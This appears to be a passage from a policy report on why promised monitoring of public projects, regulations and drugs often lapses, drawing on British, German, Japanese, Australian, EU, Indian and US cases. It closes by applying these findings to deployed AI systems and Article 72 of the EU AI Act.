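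Similarly, unmonitored systems might turn out, once checked, to perform worse than monitored ones. Avoidance would explain this, but so would bad management, since a disorganised team may both run a poor system and forget to monitor it. The council example suggests a better way to tell the two apart. Promoters who are avoiding results should do so most when decision-makers are already fairly confident, and should start asking for evaluations when a system is under threat, whereas a merely disorganised team has no reason to follow this pattern.

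A sensible decision to skip monitoring is the easiest kind to confirm, because the organisation can record its reasons when it decides. British ministers who opt out of reviewing a new regulation already have to say so at the start. A reason first given after the deadline is much less convincing.

The same lapse can also have more than one cause. A manager who has promised five checks but has time for only three has to choose which two to drop, and may well drop the ones most likely to bring bad news. Staff might honestly blame their workload in an interview, so researchers could detect such a choice only by comparing the dropped checks with the ones that were kept.

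## Interviews and surveys: what officials and AI practitioners say stopped them

Officials and AI practitioners mostly say they didn't monitor or evaluate their projects because they lacked money, time, data or interest from senior people. Very few say they were afraid of the result. These accounts give reasons that counts and site visits can't, but researchers asked each group different questions. British project teams talked about planning evaluations, German aid staff about reading them, and AI specialists in the United States about what makes monitoring hard in general. None of the researchers asked a manager why a particular promise wasn't kept.

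### Teams on British major projects

The research firms Ipsos and Ecorys interviewed teams on Britain's major government projects in 2023, as part of a review that scored the projects' evaluation plans. According to the Evaluation Task Force's *Annex* (2025), they held 42 interviews of about an hour, usually with two or more colleagues at once, and spoke to roughly 84 people in total. Most were evaluation leads, social researchers and analysts who track a project's benefits. Only three interviews were with a senior responsible owner, the official accountable for delivering the project on time and within budget. The firms therefore heard mainly from staff who wanted to evaluate, and seldom from officials with the authority to require an evaluation.

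Several interviewees said some ministers saw evaluation as a "luxury" or as something to give up when money was tight. One asked, "Where does evaluation rank in Ministerial priorities?" Another called it "the poor partner" and wondered whether policy leaders took part because they saw its value or because they felt they had to. One project had reached its fifth version before anyone evaluated it.

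Teams also said they had planned evaluation too late. Some had to launch quickly and had no time to work out what data they would need. They later found that nobody had collected the data, that it was poor, or that another department held it and had not agreed to share it. Later funding can't make up for baseline data that was never collected. A construction team without full address-level data said it should have brought in evaluators as soon as the project got its funding.

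The Evaluation Task Force's final review attributes some of the late planning behind some of these data problems to a shortage of skilled staff, and some to senior people who gave evaluation a low priority.

A few teams thought nothing was missing because their audits or performance monitoring already did the job of an evaluation. This belief is convenient for a busy team, but it may be true of some projects.

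The interviewers chose projects with the Task Force to get a mix of departments and approaches, rather than at random. The annex does not give the number of teams that named each barrier. Both firms sell evaluations, and Ipsos was already evaluating several projects on the list, so both stood to gain from a finding that government should do more evaluation.

### Analysts and policy officials blame each other

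The National Audit Office surveyed the chief analyst and the head of the policy profession in each of 16 departments for *Evaluating government spending* (2021). Seven chief analysts said that a lack of demand from senior policy colleagues was a barrier to using evaluation evidence. Ten chief analysts and eight policy heads said that departments did not design and deliver policies with enough opportunities to learn.

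Otherwise the two groups tended to blame each other. Chief analysts often said policy-makers didn't understand the evidence. Policy heads often said the evidence wasn't there when they needed it and that analysts had too little capacity to explain it. Both could be right, because analysts have little reason to prepare evidence that nobody asks for, and policy officials who keep receiving it too late will probably stop asking.

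This survey is only indirect evidence of why promised monitoring isn't carried out, because the auditors asked what stopped departments from using evaluations, and a department can complete an evaluation and then ignore it. The answer options may also have shaped the results. In *Evaluating government spending*, a set of webinar slides on the same findings, Bradburn (2022) asked the audience to choose from six barriers much like those in the survey, and the list didn't include a lack of money for evaluation or fear of a bad result. If departments were given the same list, they had little chance to name either.

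The auditors also found that departments had little to lose by not evaluating. In its 2020 spending review, the Treasury attached evaluation conditions to some departments' funding. Departments told the National Audit Office that the Treasury had no formal arrangements for checking whether they met those conditions. A department could therefore skip a promised evaluation without the Treasury noticing.

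### What monitoring costs and who pays

Only four of the 16 departments could readily say what they spent on evaluation, and only five could say how many staff worked on it. The money is usually spread across several internal budgets, so nobody sees the total and departments can't easily tell when a promised evaluation has lost its funding.

The auditors made their own estimate from published contracts. The 16 departments had bought at least £84 million of evaluation work from outside suppliers in 2019–20 and £67 million the following year. The 2019–20 contracts came to about 1p for every £100 of the £885 billion the government spent that year. This understates the effort because it leaves out evaluations by civil servants and by bodies outside the core departments. The £885 billion also includes items such as state pensions and debt interest, which few people would expect a department to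 evaluate every year.

A share of the project's budget would be a more natural measure, but it can mislead when a system needs monitoring for as long as it runs. In a hypothetical case, a department spends £2 million over two years on building an AI system and sets aside 5%, or £100,000, for monitoring. If each yearly check costs £40,000, the money covers two and a half years. Checks over eight years of use would cost £320,000, or 16% of the cost of building the system, so a 5% allocation that looks respectable in a business case would leave most of the system's life unmonitored.

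Even the £100,000 may not be available after launch. The Evaluation Task Force recommends paying for evaluation out of project budgets, which makes sense while the project lasts. But the average computing project on the major projects list lasts about eight years and the average service transformation project less than six, and the most useful evidence often comes after that. Once the system is running, the project team moves to other work and its budget closes. The unit that takes over has its own budget, and whoever set it may not have known about the promised monitoring, so the monitoring can stop without anyone deciding to cancel it.

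### German evaluations that few people read

The German development bank KfW avoids this problem because its evaluations don't depend on the project team. Each year a central evaluation unit randomly selects half of the completed projects that are ready for evaluation, and each is evaluated by someone who did not work on it. The evaluations get done, but staff say few people read them.

For *Learning from KfW's Ex-Post Evaluations?* (2023), Nicola Dörrbecker, then a master's student, interviewed 13 people about how the evaluations were used. Nine were from KfW and two were from the German development ministry, which commissions the bank's work. The ministry's policy treats evaluations as a tool for steering aid as well as accounting for it. But the KfW staff she interviewed mostly read the evaluations of their own projects, and often only the cover sheet. One ministry interviewee said the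 reports often arrived when no negotiations with the country were coming up, so officials skimmed or filed them. This interviewee thought the evaluations mattered mainly to the bank, while several of the bank's operational staff thought they mattered mainly to the ministry.

One reason is that evaluators start three to five years after the project's final review. By then the project team may no longer exist, and the remaining staff may have moved on to newer methods. One interviewee recalled that colleagues usually responded to an evaluation by saying, "We'd never use something like that nowadays". If the bank evaluated sooner, it would be too early to see whether the benefits had lasted.

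The evaluations also have to serve two purposes that call for different methods. To account for public money, the bank needs a random sample, independent evaluators and comparable ratings. A random sample includes some projects of a kind the bank no longer funds, from which there is little left to learn. To help staff learn, it would do better to choose instructive projects, report quickly and involve the people who will run the next ones.

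The ratings seem to get most of the attention. About 81% of projects have been rated successful since 2007. An interviewee from Germany's development evaluation institute doubted that rate because aid projects work in such difficult conditions, but thought it would be hard to start giving lower marks after so many years of good ones.

The evaluators seem to learn most. Staff from elsewhere in the bank do about half of the evaluations and take what they learn back to their own projects. Germany's federal auditors think some of these staff lack training in methods, so the bank accepts a risk of weaker evaluations in return for that learning.

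Dörrbecker describes her sample as illustrative. Five people at KfW turned her down for lack of time and seven never replied. Four of the 13 interviewees withdrew their consent to be quoted before publication, and the main reason they gave was that they would have no influence over how she interpreted their words. KfW released six full evaluations only after she invoked the freedom of information law. Staff at such a cautious bank may have held back their sharper criticisms. On the other hand, nobody measured how often staff opened the reports, so the claim that they are "seldom read" rests on what a few people remembered.

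### Why ministers let reviews of regulations slip

Stephen Gibson, the chair of Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee, and Kenche, a research assistant, attribute departments' missing reviews to little political benefit, low priority and fear of exposing failure (*Are regulations achieving their objectives?*, 2024). This is their own judgement, and they did not survey the officials who missed the deadlines.

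They argue that ministers raise their profile, and civil servants earn promotion, by creating new policies. A review gives a minister nothing to announce if the regulation is working well, and may embarrass the minister or a party colleague if it is failing. There may also be no parliamentary time to fix a failing regulation. Reviews are important but "never urgent", so staff are assigned to more urgent work instead.

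Fear of embarrassment is probably strongest soon after a regulation takes effect, when the people responsible are still in office. When the British government proposed in 2022 to bring most reviews forward to two years, Gibson and Kenche warned that this would leave too little "reputational distance" for an impartial verdict. But the German interviews show that if a review waits several years, the people responsible may have moved on, and so may anyone who would have used the findings.

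The government's review of the 5p charge on single-use plastic bags is more consistent with low priority than with fear of the findings. In February 2021 the government decided to raise the charge to 10p and extend it to small shops. The review, which should have informed that decision, came three months later, and the Regulatory Policy Committee rated it not fit for purpose. Ministers confident enough to double the charge can hardly have feared the review, and they didn't need it to make their decision.

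### What AI practitioners say

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. They included people who develop models, supply computing power, use AI in their own organisations and evaluate other people's systems. Rao and colleagues asked them what was missing from current monitoring, what stood in its way and what remained unsettled. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two researchers then sorted the remarks, which came from notes rather than recordings, into themes. Five groups of barriers applied to every kind of monitoring:

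- a lack of trusted methods and tools
- limited visibility into AI systems and how people use them
- the pace of change
- organisational incentives and culture
- a lack of money, computing power and skilled people

Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, how to measure it or what to do when something looked wrong. A good measure for a chatbot may be useless for a fraud model, so each team has to work out much of its own approach. Logs of what people type can also contain private information, which limits who may look at them. NIST's *New Report*, the institute's announcement of the findings, lists how often to monitor among the questions that specialists have not settled. This partly excuses public bodies for promising "regular" checks, though they could still pick an interval and change it later.

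The visibility problem arises because no single organisation sees the whole system. The developer of a model may not know what its customers use it for, and the customers can't see how the developer trained it. A company may not even know which AI tools its staff use, since some use chatbots for work through personal accounts. The law can also stop a company from sharing records that would help others monitor the same model.

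Rapid change makes existing checks go out of date. One participant said it was hard to keep up with suppliers' releases and to make sure someone could monitor each new feature before staff started using it. Human reviewers may also fall behind as a system gains users.

#### Incentives

Participants said that suppliers won't build monitoring unless customers want it, because otherwise nobody pays for it. They also complained that AI companies and the organisations using their products have little reason to worry about harm to other people. For example, someone whose benefit claim is wrongly flagged by a model is not the supplier's customer and can't ask for a better version. One participant thought that developers kept the habit of moving fast and breaking things even "in high-consequence domains".

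Companies that do monitor may have reason to keep the results to themselves. Participants said that nobody rewards them for reporting incidents, and that some have an incentive to hide information that is "socially useful, but personally disfavorable". This is the closest anyone came to Pritchett's idea that promoters may prefer ignorance, but it describes organisations that have done the test and hide a bad result.

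Rules meant to protect the public can delay studies of whether an AI system is harming people, and can discourage those who want to do them. One participant said that a study involving people could wait months for permission to start, even when it was exempt from full ethical review. By then the supplier might have replaced the model.

Participants also worried that organisations would measure the wrong things. They mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data is easy to find, and Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, a helpline that introduces a chatbot will have data on how quickly it answers, but checking whether the answers are right takes more work. If managers reward speed, the team may make the chatbot faster and less accurate.

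#### Resources

Several participants said cost was a barrier to thorough monitoring, and some said organisations might avoid it for that reason. The cost includes human reviewers and computing power, especially for AI agents that carry out long tasks. Baker and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues quote, expect developers to face a "monitorability tax", such as accepting a slightly less capable model so that people can still follow what it is doing.

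Those concerns mostly apply to the most advanced systems, and the report's discussion of resources includes no estimate of what monitoring costs. A simple check on an ordinary system can take little staff time. Suppose a public body uses a model to sort 50,000 applications a year, and a staff member spends 15 minutes re-examining each of 1,000 chosen at random. That takes 250 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work. If the model got 10% of the sample wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 8% and 12%. The sample would be nearly as informative if the body handled 500,000 applications, so checking a larger system need not take longer.

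The cost rises with the number of questions the body wants to answer. A group that makes up 2% of applicants would contribute only about 20 cases to the sample, far too few to tell whether the model treats it fairly. The body would have to draw extra cases from that group and from every other small group of concern. Detecting rare but serious errors also requires large samples. Cost is therefore a weak reason for not checking overall accuracy, but a better reason for not checking fairness to small groups.

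Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Participants said it was difficult to hire experts and train existing staff. One warned that an organisation with too few experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence", because nobody would know which problems to look for. New York City's consumer department had this problem when it checked employers' bias audits.

The workshop participants cared enough about monitoring to attend, and some of them evaluate AI systems for a living, so they do not represent all organisations that use AI. Their remarks are better evidence of what hinders willing people than of how many organisations are unwilling. Rao and colleagues also keep every remark anonymous and do not rank the barriers by how many people raised them, so a complaint from one person can look as important as one from 50.

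### How far to believe "no budget"

Lack of money is an easy reason to give because it blames nobody present. The British interviewees usually spoke alongside colleagues, in research for the Task Force that was judging their plans. They could safely say that their team was short of staff, which was probably true, but saying that their director did not want to know the result would have been a serious accusation.

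Budgets also reflect senior staff's priorities. The Evaluation Task Force reports that some senior staff saw evaluation as a luxury or a lower priority, and adds, "As a result, insufficient resources were allocated." In its later guide, based on five example evaluation plans, the Task Force found it easier to secure time and resources where senior leaders had supported evaluation from the start. Both findings suggest that senior support helps evaluation get resources, although five plans is a small sample and leaders may support projects that already have money to spare.

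"No budget" is hard to take literally on the largest projects. The average computing project on the major projects list costs £1.2 billion over its life, so a £1.2 million evaluation would be 0.1% of the total. When a team on such a project can't pay for one, it is usually because other spending was given priority. The explanation is much more believable from a small council with one data analyst.

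The government has responded to these barriers by putting evaluation duties into senior owners' appointment letters, training reviewers and offering expert advice. None of the actions in the Evaluation Task Force's progress report gives project teams extra money for evaluation. The Task Force may think that teams will find the money once their leaders care about evaluation, or it may have none to give.

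Some shortages would persist for a while even if ministers made monitoring a priority. Chief analysts told the National Audit Office that they struggled to recruit and keep skilled evaluators. In May 2026 the government was still working on a clear way for departments to buy evaluations of major projects, which suggests that even teams with a budget could have trouble spending it.

Budget papers would help to separate the two explanations. If a draft budget has a line for monitoring and the final one does not, somebody cut it, and the papers should also show what stayed in the budget. If the line was never there, the promise was unfunded from the start.

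## Comparisons and experiments: what makes promised monitoring happen

Most governments are short of money and skilled staff, yet some finish far more of their promised reviews than others. Japan's aid agency routinely evaluates its larger projects. Australia eventually completes nearly all the regulatory reviews it requires, and the European Commission usually evaluates a law before proposing to change it. Researchers have also run one good experiment, in which they changed how some Indian factories got their pollution auditors and left the rest alone.

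Four things could explain the better results:

- independent payment, where someone other than the promoter chooses and pays the evaluator
- a fixed trigger, meaning a date or event that starts the work
- publicity about who is late
- the loss of something valuable, such as a licence, if the work isn't done

They are hard to separate, because most places use several at once.

### Japan: evaluation by size and date

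The Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA) decides which finished projects to evaluate mainly by their size. According to JICA's *About Post Implementation Stage Evaluation (Ex-post Evaluation and Ex-post Monitoring)*, outside evaluators assess projects of more than 1 billion yen (roughly $6.5 million), and the agency's overseas offices assess those between 200 million and 1 billion yen. The rule does not cover smaller projects. It applies to loans, grants and technical cooperation, and JICA generally completes the evaluation within three years of the end of the project.

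The outside evaluators give each project an overall rating and work from field surveys, which the World Bank's evaluators have largely given up for individual projects. JICA usually returns to a loan project seven years after completion if the evaluation raised doubts about its effects or whether they would last. Staff then check whether the benefits have continued and whether anyone has acted on the recommendations. Few of the other systems compared here routinely do this.

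JICA pays for the evaluations itself, so they don't depend on money left in a closed project's budget, as they often do in Britain. A tender listed by DevelopmentAid (2026) invites consulting firms to bid for a package of these evaluations for the 2026 financial year. Size and completion date determine which projects are evaluated, so nobody has to argue for an evaluation.

The evaluators are independent of the project team but not of JICA, which decides who gets the next contract. Evaluations of smaller projects are even less independent, since an overseas office may be judging work it helped to run.

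JICA says its evaluation rule covers every project above 200 million yen, but such rules aren't always followed. The World Bank Group's guarantee arm had a similar rule and still didn't submit 45% of its planned evaluations. JICA's example is therefore better evidence of how to organise routine evaluation than of how often it takes place.

### Australia: a short list, usually finished late

Australia's federal government requires a post-implementation review in three situations, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Australia's Impact Analysis Framework*. A review is due within five years if officials expect a policy to have a substantial or widespread economic effect. It is due within two years if a department made a significant change without an adequate impact analysis, the Australian form of appraisal, or if the prime minister exempted the proposal from analysis, usually because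 it was urgent.

Few policies meet these conditions. According to ANAO, the Office of Impact Analysis, a branch of the prime minister's department, screened about 3,800 proposals between July 2022 and June 2024. It required an impact analysis for 97 and a later review for seven. Britain's list of reviews had about 380 entries. An Australian department may go years without having to write a review, so the few it has are much easier to finish.

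A narrow trigger also leaves room for judgement. ANAO found no internal guidance on what counts as a substantial or widespread effect. It looked at 39 assessments of proposals and found no record of why the proposals fell short of that threshold. If officials leave out a proposal that deserved a review, the missing review is never counted as unfinished.

Gibson and Kenche reported in 2024 that Australia completed close to 100% of its required reviews. The official lists broadly support that figure, but the pair's explanation of how Australia achieved it is based on a conversation with the head of the Office of Impact Analysis.

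| Date | Reviews not yet completed | Of which overdue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | 18 | 6 |
| October 2024 | 17 | 5 |
| May 2026 | 15 | 3 |

Departments had completed 83 reviews by March 2024 (Office of Impact Analysis, 2024), or 93% of the 89 that were due. The share was at least 96% by May 2026, because the number of completed reviews can only have grown.

But most of these reviews were late. The Office of Impact Analysis lists completed reviews by department. In roughly the first half of the list, from the Attorney-General's Department to Foreign Affairs and Trade, 42 entries give both the date a policy took effect and the date its review came out. Only one of these 42 reviews met the current deadline of two or five years. For the 40 policies with a two-year deadline, the median gap between the two dates was a little over three years. The longest gap, for a change to accounting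 standards, was more than seven and a half years.

That comparison is a little harsh because several entries share one report, some departments got extensions, and older reviews may have had looser deadlines. But the three policies in the group that took effect after the start of 2017 also missed the standard deadline, by three months to nearly three years.

Britain's 39% and Australia's "close to 100%" therefore can't be compared directly, because the British figure counts only reviews that departments finished on time, while the Australian one includes those finished late. Australia's record shows that departments can eventually finish nearly all the reviews on a short list, but it doesn't show that they meet their deadlines.

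Even the number of reviews counted as overdue depends on how officials treat deadlines. A review of new powers for Australia's energy market operator was due in October 2024, but officials moved the date to December 2025. The review was still unfinished in May 2026, yet the Office of Impact Analysis's *Post-implementation Reviews: Required* (2026) marks it as compliant. Another review, of a 2013 law on organised crime, has no due date because parts of the law have yet to take effect.

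The government never carried out some reviews. It decided not to review its urgent COVID-19 measures individually, although the prime minister's exemption in March 2020 would normally have triggered a review of each. It also dropped 14 reviews because the rule had lapsed or the policy had changed, which is reasonable. The prime minister set aside a review of temporary fishing powers on the grounds that permanent rules had replaced them.

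#### Who chases the late reviews

Gibson and Kenche credit the prime minister, whose officials could press other ministers to finish late reviews. The public list names the policy, the department and the due date, so a minister can't easily dispute that a review is late. But ANAO found that the rules provide no further measures to make a department finish an overdue review.

Responsibility for monitoring the reviews moved to the Treasury in July 2023. The prime minister's department told ANAO in October 2024 that it was no longer responsible for reminding late departments, and the Treasury said in March 2025 that it intended to act. The number of overdue reviews still fell from six to three over the two years to May 2026. This suggests old cases can be cleared without the prime minister's backing, although the auditors' questions may also have put pressure on departments.

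The three remaining overdue reviews all concern the media or online content. They cover a decision not to license a fourth commercial television network, a law on violent material online, and looser limits on media ownership. The oldest was due in March 2015. Ministers may be deliberately avoiding the reviews because they do not want to reopen arguments with broadcasters and internet companies. It is also plausible that the reviews were neglected, because government reorganisations moved two of them between departments.

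A completed review may not be thorough. In 2017 a department met its duty to review a ban on promoting live betting odds by certifying that a recent analysis of gambling advertising was good enough. Other reviews contain real findings. *Removing the preferential tax treatment for Offshore Banking Units* found that the change had helped get Australia off an EU list of countries with questionable tax rules. The review of a code of conduct for the sugar industry found that it had raised the industry's costs but was worthwhile overall.

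### The European Union: no new proposal without a look at the old law

The European Commission drafts EU laws, and its "evaluate first" principle requires it to evaluate an existing law before proposing to amend it. Because the next proposal is the trigger, the evaluation comes when officials have a use for it, unlike many of KfW's evaluations. But a law nobody wants to change can go unevaluated unless it has its own evaluation clause.

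The Commission followed the principle in 90% of relevant cases in 2022 and 78% in 2023, according to the annual report for 2023 by the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's analysis. The Board described the 2023 figure as broadly in line with the average for 2017 to 2022, so the 2022 figure was unusually high.

Both percentages leave out entirely new initiatives, which have no existing law to evaluate. They also seem to leave out proposals that had no impact assessment, since the Board bases the figures on the assessments it receives. The Commission can skip an assessment if it considers a proposal urgent, and such a proposal would not count as a failure to evaluate first.

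Urgent proposals have become an important exception. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) deals with complaints about proposals on companies' sustainability duties, migrant smuggling and farm policy. The Commission had skipped impact assessments and public consultations for all of them. The rules did not define urgency, and the Commission's reasons for claiming it ranged from changing political priorities to farmers' protests. In the sustainability case, Commission departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft.

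The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found maladministration and asked the European Commission to define urgency. The Commission replied that it had objective reasons to act quickly in each case. It has since published criteria in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), but they include "political context creating a need for urgent action", which could cover almost any proposal that matters to its leaders. The Commission also promised to record and explain each exception, so outsiders should at least be able to count them.

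Regelrådet (2026), Sweden's regulatory scrutiny body, recommends that the Commission evaluate its packages of simplified rules once they have been in force for some time. This would partly make up for skipping the analysis beforehand, much as Australia requires a review after the prime minister exempts a proposal from that analysis.

#### Evaluations that arrive too late to matter

The Commission can also meet the "evaluate first" requirement by doing the evaluation and the assessment of the new proposal together. Ten of the 50 impact assessments that the Board checked in 2023 were done this way. The Board judged seven of the ten evaluations adequate, but only three of the assessments used the results properly in their first draft.

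This is a predictable effect of the trigger. By the time officials start work on an amendment, they have probably decided that the law needs one, so the evaluation may become just a section they have to fill in. An earlier evaluation could show that the law was working, or that the problem was how national governments enforced it.

The quality of evaluations has also fallen. Regelrådet's *EU conference shows the need to improve quality of evaluations* (2025) reports the Board's finding that Commission evaluations reached an all-time low in 2024. Many relied too heavily on the opinions of small groups of self-selected respondents. Officials have to resubmit an impact assessment if the Board rejects it, but not an evaluation, so a team with limited time has more reason to improve the assessment.

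### Gujarat: changing who pays the auditor

Factories with high pollution potential in Gujarat, in western India, have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor who reported a breach risked losing the client, so the auditor and the factory both had reason to prefer a good result.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment with the regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new system, and the other factories continued to hire auditors as before.

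The new system combined several changes. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff returned to a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where a made-up number would look both real and acceptable.

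Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory, for extreme cases.

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of countries, because the two groups of factories should have been alike in other respects. But the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Auditors may have become honest because the factory no longer paid them, because someone might repeat their measurements, or because accuracy earned them more. A government that copied only the central pool might get a smaller effect.

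Factories under the old system were already audited, so a count of completed audits would not have revealed whether they were truthful. The experiment tested whether independent payment and checks make monitoring truthful. It doesn't show that they get neglected monitoring done, though an auditor with a central contract also has less reason to let a factory postpone a visit.

### American medicines: what a company can lose

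The FDA can approve a medicine for a serious illness early if evidence, such as shrinking tumours, makes a real benefit reasonably likely. In return, the company must run and pay for a further trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. It has a strong incentive to do so because the FDA can withdraw the approval.

Many companies were still late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined the 278 early approvals the FDA had granted since 1992. Companies had yet to finish the required trials for 104 of them, and in 35 of those cases (34%) at least one trial was past its original completion date. Those 35 are 13% of all early approvals, which understates lateness because some of the finished trials were probably late too.

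The threat of withdrawal was weaker than it looked because withdrawal could take years. The FDA gave early approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The follow-up trial, published in 2019, found no benefit, but the company fought to keep the drug on sale, and the FDA didn't withdraw it until 2023. By then patients and doctors relied on the drug, and the company had earned most of the money it could make from the approval.

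In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants an early approval. The FDA can therefore insist that the trial start while the company still wants that approval. Companies must also report on progress about every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a medicine.

The FDA has withheld approval on these grounds. In March 2024 it turned down Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab for two uses, and the company said the only obstacle was enrolment in its confirmatory trials. This is a single case, and a company that has started a trial can still finish it late. Many of the trials attached to approvals since the law are probably not due yet, so it is too early for a fair comparison with the 34%.

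### Separating the four causes

| Case | Who pays the evaluator | What starts the work | Publicity | Loss for not doing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan's aid projects | The aid agency | Completion of a project above a set size | Results published | No set penalty |
| Australian regulations | The department responsible | Two or five years in force | Late reviews listed by name | None in the rules |
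| EU laws | The Commission | A proposal to amend the law | A yearly compliance rate | A weaker case for the proposal |
| Gujarat audits (new system) | A central pool | A required audit | Not part of the experiment | Lower pay for inaccurate auditors |
| US early approvals | The company | Dates agreed with the FDA | Status of trials published | Refusal or withdrawal of approval |

A trigger is the only feature that all five cases share, but it can't be enough by itself, since British departments seem to miss most of their review deadlines. Who has to respond to the trigger may matter more. In Japan the agency starts the evaluation, while in Britain and Australia the department that wrote the rule has to start a review of its own work when its staff have other deadlines to meet.

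Publicity seems to help most with work that is nearly finished, as it probably did with Britain's backlog. But a review can stay on Australia's public list for 11 years after its due date. Journalists are unlikely to write about a late review of television licensing, and without press or political interest, a public list does little more than remind officials that the review is due.

The case for independent payment is strongest where monitoring already takes place but outsiders doubt its honesty. Independent payment may also help get monitoring done, as it seems to at KfW, but the central unit there also chooses the projects and has no competing work, so payment is only part of the arrangement.

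The American case supports economic theory's prediction that promoters will neglect a promise once they have what they wanted. A large penalty did not prevent delays when the FDA was slow to use it. Withholding approval is simpler, but it works only for tasks that can begin beforehand, so a regulator can require that a trial has started but not that the third year's monitoring is done. The nearest equivalent for later years is an approval that expires unless renewed. The Commission plans to write more such "sunset clauses" into EU laws, although they can also end a useful law because officials were slow with the paperwork.

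A fifth explanation is the amount of work. Australian officials triggered seven reviews in two years and Japan's agency ignores small projects, so both systems require less work than Britain's does. Requiring fewer reviews might raise the completion rate without any change in payment or penalties. It could also reduce the number of useful reviews if officials leave out the policies most likely to have failed.

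A government could test some of this with an experiment. The British Treasury, for instance, could take 100 promised evaluations that have no confirmed budget, pick 50 at random, and pay for them from a central fund, with an evaluator chosen by the Treasury. If the funded group finished 40 and the others 15, a lack of money and independent management would explain much of the failure. If the funded group also finished only 15, the cause would more likely be missing data or managers who won't cooperate.

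## What the evidence implies for monitoring deployed AI systems

Promoters of AI systems have much the same reasons to let monitoring lapse as promoters of roads, dams and regulations. But AI differs from a road in ways that make some monitoring much cheaper and some much harder, so a monitoring commitment written for a road would suit an AI system poorly.

### How AI differs from roads and regulations

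An AI system can log every input and output, whereas a highways agency has to install a counter or send somebody out to learn how many vehicles use a new road. From these logs, a team can automate a daily report on what share of claims a model flagged, how often staff overruled it, and whether this month's applicants resemble last year's.

These logs record what the system did, but not whether it was right. If a model flags 10 of every 100 benefit claims and officers examine only those 10, they may learn within weeks how many were fraudulent. They learn nothing about the other 90 unless they also examine some of them at random, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does with its advances model. Their findings on the 10 can also change if claimants win appeals a year later. If the share of flagged claims rises from 10% to 16%, officers can't tell from the logs whether the model has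 gone wrong or fraud has increased.

AI systems also change faster than they are reviewed. When World Bank evaluators returned to a road three or four years after completion, they were assessing the same road. If Canada's immigration department follows its plan to retrain its visa model every three months, it will have used 20 versions by a five-year review. Monitoring therefore has to start again with each new version, regardless of the review schedule.

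The same speed makes monitoring more useful, because staff can act on a bad result. A government can often go back to last month's model within a day, whereas it can't move a dam built in the wrong place.

The hardest difference to deal with is the split between provider and deployer. A highways agency controls both the road and the traffic counts. A benefits office that buys an AI tool holds the claims, appeals and complaints but can't retrain the model, while the provider can retrain it but sees little of what happens to claimants. Specialists at NIST's workshops described the same lack of visibility. A monitoring duty placed on only the provider or only the deployer will fail if the other doesn't cooperate.

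### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the providers of AI systems and the organizations that deploy them. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that covers some uses of AI in fields such as hiring and public benefits, and AI safety components in some regulated products.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up and document a monitoring system. The monitoring system must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can tell whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must base this work on a written plan, a legally binding monitoring commitment that forms part of the AI system's technical documentation.

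Much of the data "may be provided by deployers", in the article's words. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

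This arrangement is weak because the provider writes the instructions. If it asks the deployer only to "check performance regularly", the deployer can comply by doing very little, and the provider will receive little data. A provider that prefers not to learn about problems therefore has some control over how many are reported to it.

The log rule could also undermine yearly checks. A deployer that keeps logs for only the minimum period will have deleted the records from January to May before a check in December. The Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a provider that plans yearly checks should ask deployers to keep logs for at least a year.

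#### When the duty starts

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The dates below come from that regulation and match the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act starts to apply, formally including Article 72 |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's deadline for guidance on monitoring plans |
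| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses, such as hiring and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Public authorities' older systems must comply |

The EU did not postpone the part of the AI Act that contains Article 72. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general application date is unchanged. But the EU did postpone the part that defines high-risk systems and sets the requirements that the monitoring has to check. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, includes access to essential services among the listed high-risk uses. Article 72 therefore probably has no practical effect on a benefits tool until December 2027.

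Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats the monitoring duty as binding on providers of AI in regulated products since August 2026, but the Commission's timeline dates the rules for these products from August 2028. A court or the Commission may have to settle which date applies. Either way, nobody will have a year of Article 72 monitoring results from a benefits tool before the end of 2028.

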